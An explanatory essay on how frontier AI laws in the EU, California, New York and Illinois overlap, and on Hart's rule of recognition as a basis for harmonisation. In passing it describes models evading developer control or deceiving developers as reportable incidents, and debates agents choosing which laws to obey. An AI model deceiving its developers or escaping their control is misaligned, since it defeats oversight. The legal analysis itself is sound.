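# Harmonising frontier AI obligations across jurisdictions through shared legal criteria

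## The frontier AI laws that can bind the same developer

Frontier AI laws put special duties on companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California enacted the first US statute on the subject in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed within ten months. AI models cross borders easily, so a single company can owe duties under all of these laws for the same model. Governments have several ways to spare such a company needless duplication. One is harmonisation, which means making the content of their rules the same or closely similar.

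The legal questions depend on what a legal order is: a body of law with its own institutions for making, identifying and applying rules. California is a legal order, with its own legislature, courts and attorney general. The United States, of which California is a part, and the European Union are also legal orders.

### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model above a legal threshold, usually an amount of training computation, that triggers special duties. A model can fall well behind the best and still be a frontier model in law, because the threshold does not change as the technology improves.

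Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations used to adjust a model's internal numbers repeatedly until its outputs fit the training data. The three US state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach it, and 100,000 such chips would need about twelve days. The count includes later rounds of training as well as the original run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

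Legislators worry about what a model can do, but they set thresholds by training computation, mostly because nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not yet exist, whereas a developer knows its computing budget in advance. The text of the Californian statute, available in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), supports this explanation. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the thresholds, considering whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training computation does well on the first two criteria and less well on verification, since the developer keeps the records. It is also only a proxy for danger, because as training methods improve, a later model can match an earlier one with less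 computation and fall below the threshold.

The heavier duties in the three states apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Revenue is a fair guide to which developers can afford a compliance department, but a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. California's legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to follow the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies, but that smaller companies' models may one day need legislation too. The main fines also depend on the revenue test. A well-funded start-up with a huge model and no sales must still report incidents in all three states, but the civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large frontier developers.

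The EU sets a lower compute threshold and has no revenue test. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the EU's name for a frontier model. The provider may try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, may designate models below the threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be a frontier model in the EU but unregulated in California under these statutes.

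### The European Union

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), adopted by the European Parliament and the Council, covers far more than frontier models, from social scoring to the software in medical devices. Its rules on general-purpose models apply to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. All such providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

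Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, carry out adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). They must notify the Commission's AI Office when a model falls into this category. Systemic risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Following a code of practice is one way for providers to show that they comply.

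These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, require access to a model for its own evaluation, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. Fines on model providers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover; for a company with turnover of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028. People commonly describe it as a postponement of the AI Act, but The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the power to fine model providers has applied since August 2026.

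The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information before the end of that month. Mondaq, a legal news site, dates them to 29 August, while Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One group of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The maximum fine for ignoring one is the same €15 million or 3%.

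American developers are among the targets of EU oversight. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their text, and all three address "catastrophic risk". They define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human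 supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks. The developer therefore sets many of its own obligations, and the state can penalise it for breaking them. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks they find in their internal use of their models.

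California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Developers must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

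The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* traces how New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was weakened. The legislature's version would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53, and she signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended law drops the release ban and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

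The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports within 72 hours and can write further rules. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, renew it every two years, and share the cost of running the office. The attorney general sues for violations, as in California.

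Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in stages from 1 January 2027, though some summaries misstate the stages. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the official text, requires disclosure statements and incident reports within 72 hours starting in 2027, but delays the framework and a yearly audit until 1 January 2028. Reports go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The maximum fines match New York's.

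Illinois, unlike California and New York, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, and to publish the auditor's report with redactions. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that the pool of qualified auditors will be small at first, since financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

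### South Korea, China, Japan and the United Kingdom

South Korea's framework act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. It imposes safety duties on models trained with at least 10^26 operations, though the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. China has regulated public generative AI services since August 2023 through security assessments and filings with the authorities. These rules apply when a service is offered to the public, regardless of the size of the training run. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on cooperation and government guidance and carries no fines. The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute, and its AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers.

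### One developer under four laws

The test case throughout is a hypothetical company headquartered in San Francisco with annual revenue above $500 million. It has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and sells access to that model to customers in New York, Illinois and the European Union, so all four laws apply to it.

| Law | Why it reaches the developer | Start date | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
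| EU AI Act | Supplies a model above 10^25 operations to the EU market | Duties 2 August 2025, enforcement 2 August 2026 | AI Office of the European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Model above 10^26 operations, revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, and the model is deployed "in whole or in part" in New York | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general, with an office in the Department of Financial Services |
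| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds, with sales in Illinois | 1 January 2027, framework and audit 1 January 2028 | Attorney general, with the state emergency management agency |

In December 2026 the developer owes duties under two of these laws, and on 1 January 2027 the number rises to four. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. The California and Illinois laws set no such general limit, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), although Illinois ties its filing requirement to activity in the state. The difference hardly matters for this developer, which does business in all three states, but it could matter in court, because a law that reaches conduct wholly outside the state is easier to challenge as a burden on trade between states.

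If the developer loses control of its model in March 2027 and someone is seriously hurt, it must report to the Office of Emergency Services in California, the new office in New York, two recipients in Illinois and the AI Office in Brussels. The ordinary deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states, while the AI Act calls for a report without undue delay. A developer that reports promptly to everyone can meet all these duties, but reporting to one authority does not discharge the duty to report to another. The duties in all three state statutes apply in addition to duties under other law, with a limited exception for federal rules that a state chooses to accept.

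Within a single legal system, some authority can usually settle such overlaps. SB 53 overrides newer city and county rules on the catastrophic risks of frontier models, and Illinois also reserves the subject to the state. Congress could preempt, or override, the state laws, but it has passed no frontier AI statute. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to act, the Daily Herald reported. Even a federal statute would leave the EU's AI Act in force, because neither Congress nor the European Parliament can repeal the other jurisdiction's laws. No legislature or court has authority over both jurisdictions to decide whose rules prevail.

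## The difference between a valid, a binding and an applicable rule

When the San Francisco developer's lawyers ask whether "the law requires" something, they are asking four questions, and the answers can differ. A rule is valid if it passes a legal order's own tests for belonging to that order. In California, the usual test is that both houses of the legislature passed the rule and the governor signed it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart traced such tests to a shared practice among officials, which he called the rule of recognition. A rule is binding if those it addresses have a legal duty to comply. A valid rule is applicable if it covers the particular person, model or event, which can depend on whether it reaches conduct abroad. A rule is enforceable if some authority has the legal power to compel compliance or punish a breach.

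### How the four come apart

A rule can be valid without being binding. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, encourages but expressly does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the computing threshold. The legislature passed this provision in the same vote as the duties around it, so it is just as much Californian law, but a developer that ignores it breaches no duty. EU institutions can also adopt a class of acts called "recommendations", which have no binding force under the EU's founding treaties.

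The audit duty in the Illinois statute is valid and mandatory but does not yet apply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that no developer has to hire an auditor before January 2028. Even after that date, the duty will not cover a developer with revenue of $400 million, because the threshold is $500 million.

A rule can bind and apply even when the regulator cannot enforce it. During the first year of the AI Act's duties for model providers, a provider that ignored them was breaking EU law, but the AI Office could not yet fine anyone. In California a similar gap is permanent, because SB 53 requires small frontier developers to report incidents but sets no civil penalty for failing to.

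A rule can apply in a court without belonging to that court's legal order. If a contract names New York law and the parties go before a Californian judge, the judge will normally decide the dispute by New York's contract rules. Those rules are not Californian law, but they apply because a Californian rule on conflicts of laws requires the judge to use them. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes jurisdiction (which court may hear a case) from applicable law (whose rules decide it).

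Courts mainly use this technique in private disputes. They have traditionally refused to enforce another country's penal and regulatory law, so the European Commission could not count on a San Francisco court to collect an AI Act fine. Article 54 of the Act partly addresses this by requiring providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before they put a model on the market. The AI Office then has someone in Europe to question, but collecting a fine still depends on the company having money or business there. The hypothetical developer has both because it has European customers.

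A rule can be adopted through the correct procedure and still be invalid. If San Francisco adopted an ordinance in 2027 on how frontier developers must manage catastrophic risk, it would bind nobody, even if the city's board had voted on it and published it properly, because SB 53 displaces local rules on that subject adopted since the start of 2025.

### A voluntary code with legal effects

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is harder to classify. Independent experts drafted it at the AI Office's invitation, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all model providers, and one on safety and security for providers of systemic-risk models. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate such codes, but signing is voluntary.

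The legal effect comes from Articles 53 and 55, which contain the duties. Both let a provider rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request) is available. A provider that meets a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, so the regulator has to show that the provider does not comply. The Code creates no such presumption, and its preamble states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company could therefore keep every commitment in the Code and still breach the Act. It could also break a commitment without breaching the Act if it met the underlying duty in some other way.

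Signing the Code still makes supervision more predictable, because the Commission has told signatories that it will concentrate on whether they follow the Code. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments in codes into account when it sets a fine. As adopted in 2024, Article 56 also allowed the Commission to approve a code by a formal act and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Commission did not do so in August 2025, when it and the board of member states' representatives assessed the Code as adequate. Even general validity would probably have left signature voluntary, because Articles 53 and 55 let providers that do not adhere to an approved code comply by other means.

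Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has the same duties under the Act. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission judges whether they are adequate. Nobody can fine Meta merely for departing from the Code. Kaplan's complaint has some force in practice, because officials judging an unfamiliar safety process will be tempted to compare it with the Code. But the legal test is adequacy, and Meta could challenge the Commission in the EU's courts if it required Meta to follow the Code instead.

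xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. It can therefore rely on the Code for Article 55's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, but, like Meta, it has to show by other means that it meets the documentation and copyright duties in Article 53.

### Rules that a developer writes for itself

Under SB 53 a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Suppose the hypothetical developer's framework says that no model that can give expert-level help with a pathogen goes on sale until an outside team has tested its safeguards. Before 2026, breaking that promise would mainly have embarrassed the company. Now California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million, because failing to comply with one's own framework is a violation. From 2028, breaking the same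 promise could violate the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The combined maximum penalty would be $3 million if it were a first violation in each state, and $7 million if New York and Illinois could both treat it as a repeat ($1 million in California and $3 million in each of the others).

The valid rule is the statutory one, which in effect requires a company to do what it wrote, and the company supplies the content of that duty. The company's sentence about pathogens is not itself valid law, since the legislature never voted on it and it binds no other developer. Two companies subject to the same section of SB 53 can therefore owe quite different duties. Contracts work in much the same way, in that the law makes an agreement binding between the parties without turning its clauses into legislation.

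The weakness is that the company that owes the duty also decides what it contains. The California statute lists ten topics that a framework must address, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of unreleased models, but the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The statute sets no minimum level of safety, and it does not let the state reject a framework or block a later change. A developer that makes a material modification need only publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. The penalty may make things worse, because companies can be fined for breaking their own commitments, which gives them a reason to keep those commitments vague.

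There are some checks on this. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The version of the bill published by the Illinois General Assembly goes further and requires the yearly auditor to describe any material deviation, explain the reasons for it and recommend improvements. However, an auditor cannot precisely compare conduct with a vague promise, so the main pressure to write precise frameworks comes from publicity.

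A developer's safety framework has a different legal effect in the EU than in California. The safety chapter of the EU Code also commits its signatories to write one, which then serves as evidence. If a developer departed from its framework's sentence about pathogens, the departure itself would be a violation in California, whereas in the EU the AI Office would still have to determine whether the company had met Article 55.

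### Guidance that borrows its force

US federal agencies publish guidance on AI, such as the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This guidance imposes no duties on companies, but it could become binding in two ways under SB 53.

One way a guidance document can become binding is through formal designation. California's Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation that names a federal guidance document on incident reporting, and a developer may then declare that it will comply with that document instead of California's own reporting rules. Once it has done so, failing to meet the guidance violates SB 53. The federal agency need not agree, and its document does not change. The guidance binds the developer only while the statute, the Office's regulation and the developer's declaration all remain in effect. The developer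 can withdraw its declaration, and the Office must revoke the regulation if the guidance no longer meets the statutory conditions. Without that duty to revoke, a federal agency could loosen California's rules by editing its own document.

A voluntary standard can also become binding through the developer's framework, which must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards. Describing an approach to a standard creates no duty to follow it. But if the developer writes that it will follow the NIST document, its duty in California to comply with its own framework would make that voluntary federal text binding on it.

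### How far each law reaches

Under Article 2, the AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Placing on the market means making the model available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, and a free release can count. A wider clause covers foreign providers and users of AI systems, meaning finished applications, when people in the EU use the output, but it does not cover models as such. Article 55 also limits the content of the provider's duties by territory, requiring it to assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level".

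New York and Illinois both use the phrase "in whole or in part in this State". In New York it limits the whole law, though one training team in Manhattan would probably satisfy it. In the Illinois General Assembly's text it appears only in the section on disclosure statements, so the duties to write a framework, hire an auditor and report incidents have no such limit.

SB 53 has no territorial wording for developers. It defines a frontier developer as any person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and does not require that the person be in California or do business there. A court would be unlikely to apply the statute to a Japanese company that trains in Osaka and sells only in Japan, even though the text literally covers it. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the Supreme Court of California restated the presumption that state statutes do not govern events outside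 the state unless the legislature clearly intended it, and SB 53's silence is poor evidence of that intention.

The table applies these rules to a model above every threshold, assuming all the state duties have started. The first three rows concern the hypothetical developer.

| Situation | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research use inside the San Francisco office only | No | Yes | No | No disclosure statement; other duties unclear |
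| Sales to customers in Paris only | Yes | Yes | No | No disclosure statement; other duties unclear |
| Sales to customers in New York only | No | Yes | Yes | No disclosure statement; other duties unclear |
| A Japanese developer selling only in Japan | No | Literally yes, probably no | No | No disclosure statement; other duties unclear |

California's law therefore reaches furthest for companies based in the state. It covers internal use, and the most capable models may be used only internally for months before release. Its reporting duty also extends to any critical safety incident "pertaining to" the developer's frontier models, wherever it happens. If the San Francisco company lost control of its model and someone in Toronto died as a result, the company would have to report the incident to California's emergency office.

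### Law-following AI and the question of whose law

All these duties fall on companies. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose placing duties on AI agents as well, meaning systems that carry out computer-based tasks as competently as a human expert. They argue that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal methods. The law does not currently treat software as able to owe duties, so they would create a new category of "legal actor" with duties but no rights. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, also describe an approach that needs no new statute, in which developers would design agents to behave as if the rules for humans covered them, whether or not they do. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives a reason not to wait for the legal question to be settled,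 because an agent's actions will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, whatever its legal status.

Either approach needs a criterion for whose law counts. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to ethics as a constraint partly because people agree much more widely on the authoritative sources of law, such as the Constitution, statutes, regulations and case law. But that agreement exists within a legal order, so it does not tell an agent which order's sources to consult when its user is in Chicago and the other party is in Lyon. One of the ten research questions at the end of their article is which laws an agent should have to follow, but they sort the laws by importance (murder before jaywalking) and never ask about jurisdiction.

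Their suggestion for unclear cases has the same gap. They propose that an agent might predict how a court would rule, much as US federal courts make an "Erie guess" about how a state's highest court would decide a point of state law. But a federal court first settles which state's law governs, using the conflict-of-laws rules of the state where it sits. An agent does not sit anywhere in this sense, so it would still need the missing criterion for deciding which law applies before it could predict a ruling.

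Kolt and colleagues ask which jurisdiction's law should apply to an AI agent. The answer could depend on where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, or where the people affected by its actions are. They also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose among these criteria. They settle neither question, but they suggest technical aids such as geolocation data, contract terms that name a jurisdiction, and legal databases for each jurisdiction that the agent can search.

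Suppose the hypothetical developer's agent runs on servers in Ireland, takes instructions from a user in Chicago and sends emails that defraud a pensioner in Lyon. Irish, Illinois, Californian and French law are all candidates. A French court would probably apply French law to the pensioner's civil claim, because under EU rules the place of the damage usually decides. Regulatory statutes, by contrast, each define their own reach, and several can cover one event, as the table shows. Kolt and colleagues write of determining "the applicable jurisdiction" for each decision, but an agent that looked for only one jurisdiction would overlook duties that apply at the same time under other laws.

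If an agent had to obey every law that claims to cover its conduct, any government, including one with oppressive laws, could steer agents around the world by drafting its statutes broadly. Kolt and colleagues hold that a well-aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. They also admit that letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law, and they offer international human rights law as one possible backstop.

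Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, includes an objection that agents that comply automatically come close to perfect enforcement. Rules that officials rarely enforce would then take full effect, perhaps more strictly than legislators intended. For example, SB 53 doesn't specify its geographic scope. Courts and prosecutors keep it from being applied to the Japanese company, but an agent that followed the text literally would apply it. Whether an agent should read literally is contested, and the workshop's participants noted that a designer must decide whether it interprets laws by their text or by their purpose. The right choice may depend on the jurisdiction, since the EU's Court of Justice gives purpose more weight than the present US Supreme Court does. Tests of legal ability are also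 tied to jurisdictions, so a good score on American law is weak evidence of competence in French law.

Some participants objected to giving agents duties at all. One worry was that duties without rights are unworkable, because a fair finding that an agent broke the law might require giving it a lawyer and an appeal. The proceedings concede this point. Another worry was that discussing an agent's duties draws attention away from its developer. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers would themselves have to ensure that their agents follow the law. Under the statutes now in force, an agent's mistake about which jurisdiction's law applies would not excuse the company, which would still owe its own duties under every law that in fact covered it.

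## How a legal order identifies its law, and whether several could share the test

A judge in Sacramento treats SB 53 as law and the AI Act as foreign law, and a judge in Luxembourg does the reverse. If both used the same test for what counts as law, and it included a ranking to resolve conflicts, the developer's four sets of duties would form a single system. H. L. A. Hart gave the most influential account of such tests in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart wrote mostly about single legal orders, but his account also shows what officials in several orders would have to do to share a test.

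### The rule of recognition

Hart distinguished primary rules, which tell people what they must or must not do, from secondary rules, which are rules about rules. The duty in SB 53 to report a critical safety incident within 15 days is a primary rule. Payandeh, in *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart* (2010), sets out Hart's argument for why a society needs secondary rules. Hart starts from a small community that lives by custom alone, where nobody can settle a doubt about what the rules are, change them on purpose, or decide with authority that someone has broken one. A rule of recognition removes the uncertainty, rules of change let someone make new rules, and rules of adjudication give someone the power to decide disputes.

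*The Foundations of a Legal System*, the sixth chapter of Hart's book, describes the official practice that makes up a rule of recognition. Judges seldom state the rule, but they show that they accept it by what they look for when identifying law. A Californian judge who wants to know whether SB 53 is law checks how it was enacted, not whether it was a good idea. A speed limit can be valid even if every driver ignores it, but a rule of recognition exists only if officials follow it. The rule is neither valid nor invalid, because it is the test of validity. Hart compared asking for proof that the rule is valid to asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris, then the ultimate test of measurement in metres, was itself correct.

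Most legal orders recognise several sources of law and rank them. A source is supreme if its rules prevail over conflicting rules from any other source. A legal order can have a supreme source without a legally unlimited legislature, as in the United States, where the Constitution is supreme and every legislature is subject to legal limits. A source can also rank below another without deriving from it. English courts recognise both custom and statute as law and rank statute higher, but custom's legal status does not depend on Parliament's tacit approval.

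Hart also distinguished accepting a rule of recognition from describing it. When a judge in Sacramento writes that the law requires a report within 15 days, she is using the Californian test as her own. A lawyer in Paris may write that Californian officials treat as law whatever their legislature passes and their governor signs, but he is describing a practice he takes no part in, even if he knows the subject better than the judge does. His description does not make SB 53 law in France. Regulators in Brussels and Sacramento could likewise become experts on each other's statutes without either accepting the other's test.

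Hart held that a legal order exists only if people generally obey its valid rules and its officials accept the rule of recognition as a common standard. People may obey for any reason, including fear. Accepting the rule of recognition requires officials to follow it themselves and criticise colleagues who depart from it.

### Austin's sovereign and Kelsen's basic norm

Hart was replacing the theory of John Austin (1790–1859), who held that laws are a sovereign's orders backed by threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Austin* describes him as widely considered the creator of analytical jurisprudence. In *Sovereign and Subject*, the fourth chapter of his book, Hart attacks the definition of the sovereign as the person or body whom most of a society habitually obeys and who habitually obeys nobody else.

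Habitual obedience does not explain how law and the power to make it continue when officials change. Gavin Newsom, the governor who signed SB 53, leaves office in January 2027, and the statute will remain law although his successor had no part in it. The successor will also be able to sign valid bills on the first day, before anyone has a habit of obeying the new governor. Both facts make sense only if a rule gives power to the office. Austin's theory also has trouble explaining legal limits on a legislature, such as those the state and federal constitutions place on California's. The San Francisco developer regularly obeys California, Congress and the EU, so it is hard to say which of them is its sovereign. For Austin, a test common to all countries would need a world sovereign, and since none exists, he classed international law as a kind of morality.

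Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist, ended the chain of validity in a different place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law*, he saw law as a system of norms, meaning statements about how people ought to behave. Facts about a parliament's actions do not by themselves yield an "ought", so he thought the chain must end in a norm. What he called the basic norm is that people ought to obey the constitution, or those who laid down the first one. Nobody enacted this norm, but lawyers presuppose it whenever they treat anything as valid law.

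Hart had two main objections to Kelsen's account. First, whether a legal order has an ultimate test, and what that test contains, are questions of fact that anyone can answer by watching courts and officials, and calling the test a hypothesis obscures this. Second, if officials already use a constitution to identify law, a further rule telling them to obey it adds nothing. The founding of the United States shows how the two views differ. The Articles of Confederation required every state to agree to any change, but the 1787 Constitution required only nine of the thirteen states to ratify it, and the new government started work in 1789 with two states still outside. The change was therefore irregular under the Articles. For Hart, the irregularity stopped mattering once officials used the new Constitution to identify law. A follower of Kelsen would add that officials must also be presupposing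 that people ought to obey it.

Adil Ahmad Haque defends Kelsen in *International Law*, a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. He argues that the basic norm cannot duplicate a social fact, because a statement about what people ought to do never repeats a statement about what they do. This seems logically right, but Hart's practical point still holds, since a lawyer cannot learn from a presupposition which test Californian judges actually use.

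The dispute affects how easily several legal orders could count as one. Edwards (2025) explains in *Hans Kelsen, international law and the 'primitive' legal order* that, from the 1920s, Kelsen treated international law as a unified system resting on a presupposed basic norm. He also thought that a jurist must see national and international law as parts of one system. On that view, unity comes from how lawyers think about law, whereas Hart's view requires evidence that officials in the different jurisdictions actually use a common test.

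### One European and one Californian duty, traced to the source

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer to report serious incidents to the AI Office. This requirement is valid because the European Parliament and the Council adopted the Act by the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, and because Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets them harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. The EU's Court of Justice can annul a law that exceeds this internal market power, as it did in 2000 with a directive that banned most tobacco advertising. A developer contesting a fine could argue that Article 55 exceeds it too.

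No higher EU rule makes the Treaty law. The member states ratified it, but since the 1960s the Court of Justice has held that the founding treaties created a legal order of their own. In Hart's terms, the chain of validity ends in a practice: the Court, the Commission and the other institutions use the treaties as their ultimate test of what counts as EU law. Some national constitutional courts instead trace the chain back to their own constitutions, so the EU and its members have rival claims to final authority.

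California's duty to report incidents is in the state's Business and Professions Code, where SB 53 placed it. SB 53 is valid because a majority of each house passed it and the governor signed it, as required by the state constitution that voters adopted in 1879. The duty must also pass a federal test. Because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme, a court would refuse to apply the duty if it conflicted with a federal statute.

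Hart's distinction between lower rank and derived status applies here. Californian law gives way to federal law but, on the usual view, does not get its status from it. Californians adopted their first constitution in 1849, ten months before Congress admitted the state, and the Tenth Amendment refers to powers "reserved" to the states. The Californian chain therefore ends in two practices: state officials use the state constitution to identify state law, and state and federal officials both rank the US Constitution above it.

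The European and Californian chains have no rules in common. The two duties closely resemble each other, but a court explaining why either one is law would not mention the other.

### Three meanings of a shared test

In its most ambitious form, a shared test would be a single rule of recognition that officials everywhere accept. This would merge their legal orders into one, leaving nothing to coordinate, because on Hart's account officials form a single order when they accept a common test that ranks their rules. A Californian judge would have to apply an EU regulation that passed the test, even if no Californian or federal rule had admitted it. She would also have to regard a judge in Luxembourg who ignored a valid Californian statute as making a legal mistake. When rules conflicted, both judges would have to use the same ranking to decide which one gives way.

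Separate territories have shared a test for identifying law. Courts in British colonies once accepted that whatever Parliament enacted in Westminster was law for the colony. Hart describes how this ended when the courts of the former colonies stopped treating Westminster's statutes as a source of law, often while keeping a constitution that Westminster had written. The constitution's text stayed the same, but local acceptance now made it law, and its origin became a historical fact. English courts could still hold that Westminster had power over the former colony, and they would be correct in English law, but there would in fact be two legal orders. The American states had moved the other way when they accepted a common supreme constitution.

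No single field, such as aviation or finance, has a common rule of recognition, and it is hard to see how one could. A rule of recognition is a legal order's ultimate test for all of its law. If a judge used an international test for aviation only because her own constitution required it, her constitution would still be the ultimate test. A treaty could not create a common rule merely by declaring one. The ultimate rule is always customary and never legislated, as the philosopher John Gardner writes in *Hart, H.L.A. (1907-92)*, and officials develop it gradually, often by accident, while they think they are applying it. A treaty might start such a practice, but judges would have to continue it.

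In a more modest arrangement, each legal order keeps its own ultimate rule, but all of those rules recognise the same outside source. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 and its successor, the Montreal Convention of 1999, set out when an airline must compensate an injured passenger. American courts apply them because the US Constitution makes treaties part of federal law, French courts because the French constitution gives ratified treaties force, and British courts because Parliament brought them into British law by statute. The judges need not accept one another's tests for what counts as law, but they do have to interpret the shared text with some regard to each other's rulings. In *Air France v. Saks* (1985), the US Supreme Court looked at how French and other foreign courts had read the word "accident" in the Warsaw Convention, then defined it as an unexpected or unusual event external to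 the passenger. Twenty years later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, started from that definition when passengers sued over blood clots that they blamed on long flights.

Legal orders that share a source of law can rank it differently. France places ratified treaties above its statutes. In the United States treaties and federal statutes have equal rank, so Congress can override a treaty domestically by passing a later, conflicting statute, though the country would still be in breach of its obligations to the other parties. A frontier AI treaty could work like the airline conventions and base a developer's duties in several countries on one text, but a later statute could override that text in a country where treaties and statutes have equal rank. A legislature can also recognise an outside source on its own, as California did when it let developers choose to follow designated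 federal guidance on incident reporting.

A legal order that admits a source of law changes only its own law. Hart imagines a British statute declaring that Tsarist law is still the law of Russia. English courts would have to apply Tsarist law in cases with a Russian element, but the law in Russia would not change.

The least demanding kind of sharing is similarity. California, New York and Illinois all treat as law a bill that two houses pass and the governor signs. The states did not have to coordinate to arrive at the same test, and most democracies have roughly similar ones. The similarity has no legal effect. If New York enacted a word-for-word copy of SB 53, it would bind nobody in California, and neither state's courts would have to follow the other's interpretation of the shared wording.

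Similar tests of validity are also easy to confuse with similar tests of applicability. The computing threshold that the three state laws share only decides which developers each law covers. Legislatures can share such a test by copying it, without changing how their legal orders identify law. Most proposals for common frontier AI rules need only this, sometimes with an agreed outside text, and do not need a common rule of recognition. International law is one of the few places where lawyers claim to have found such a rule across countries.

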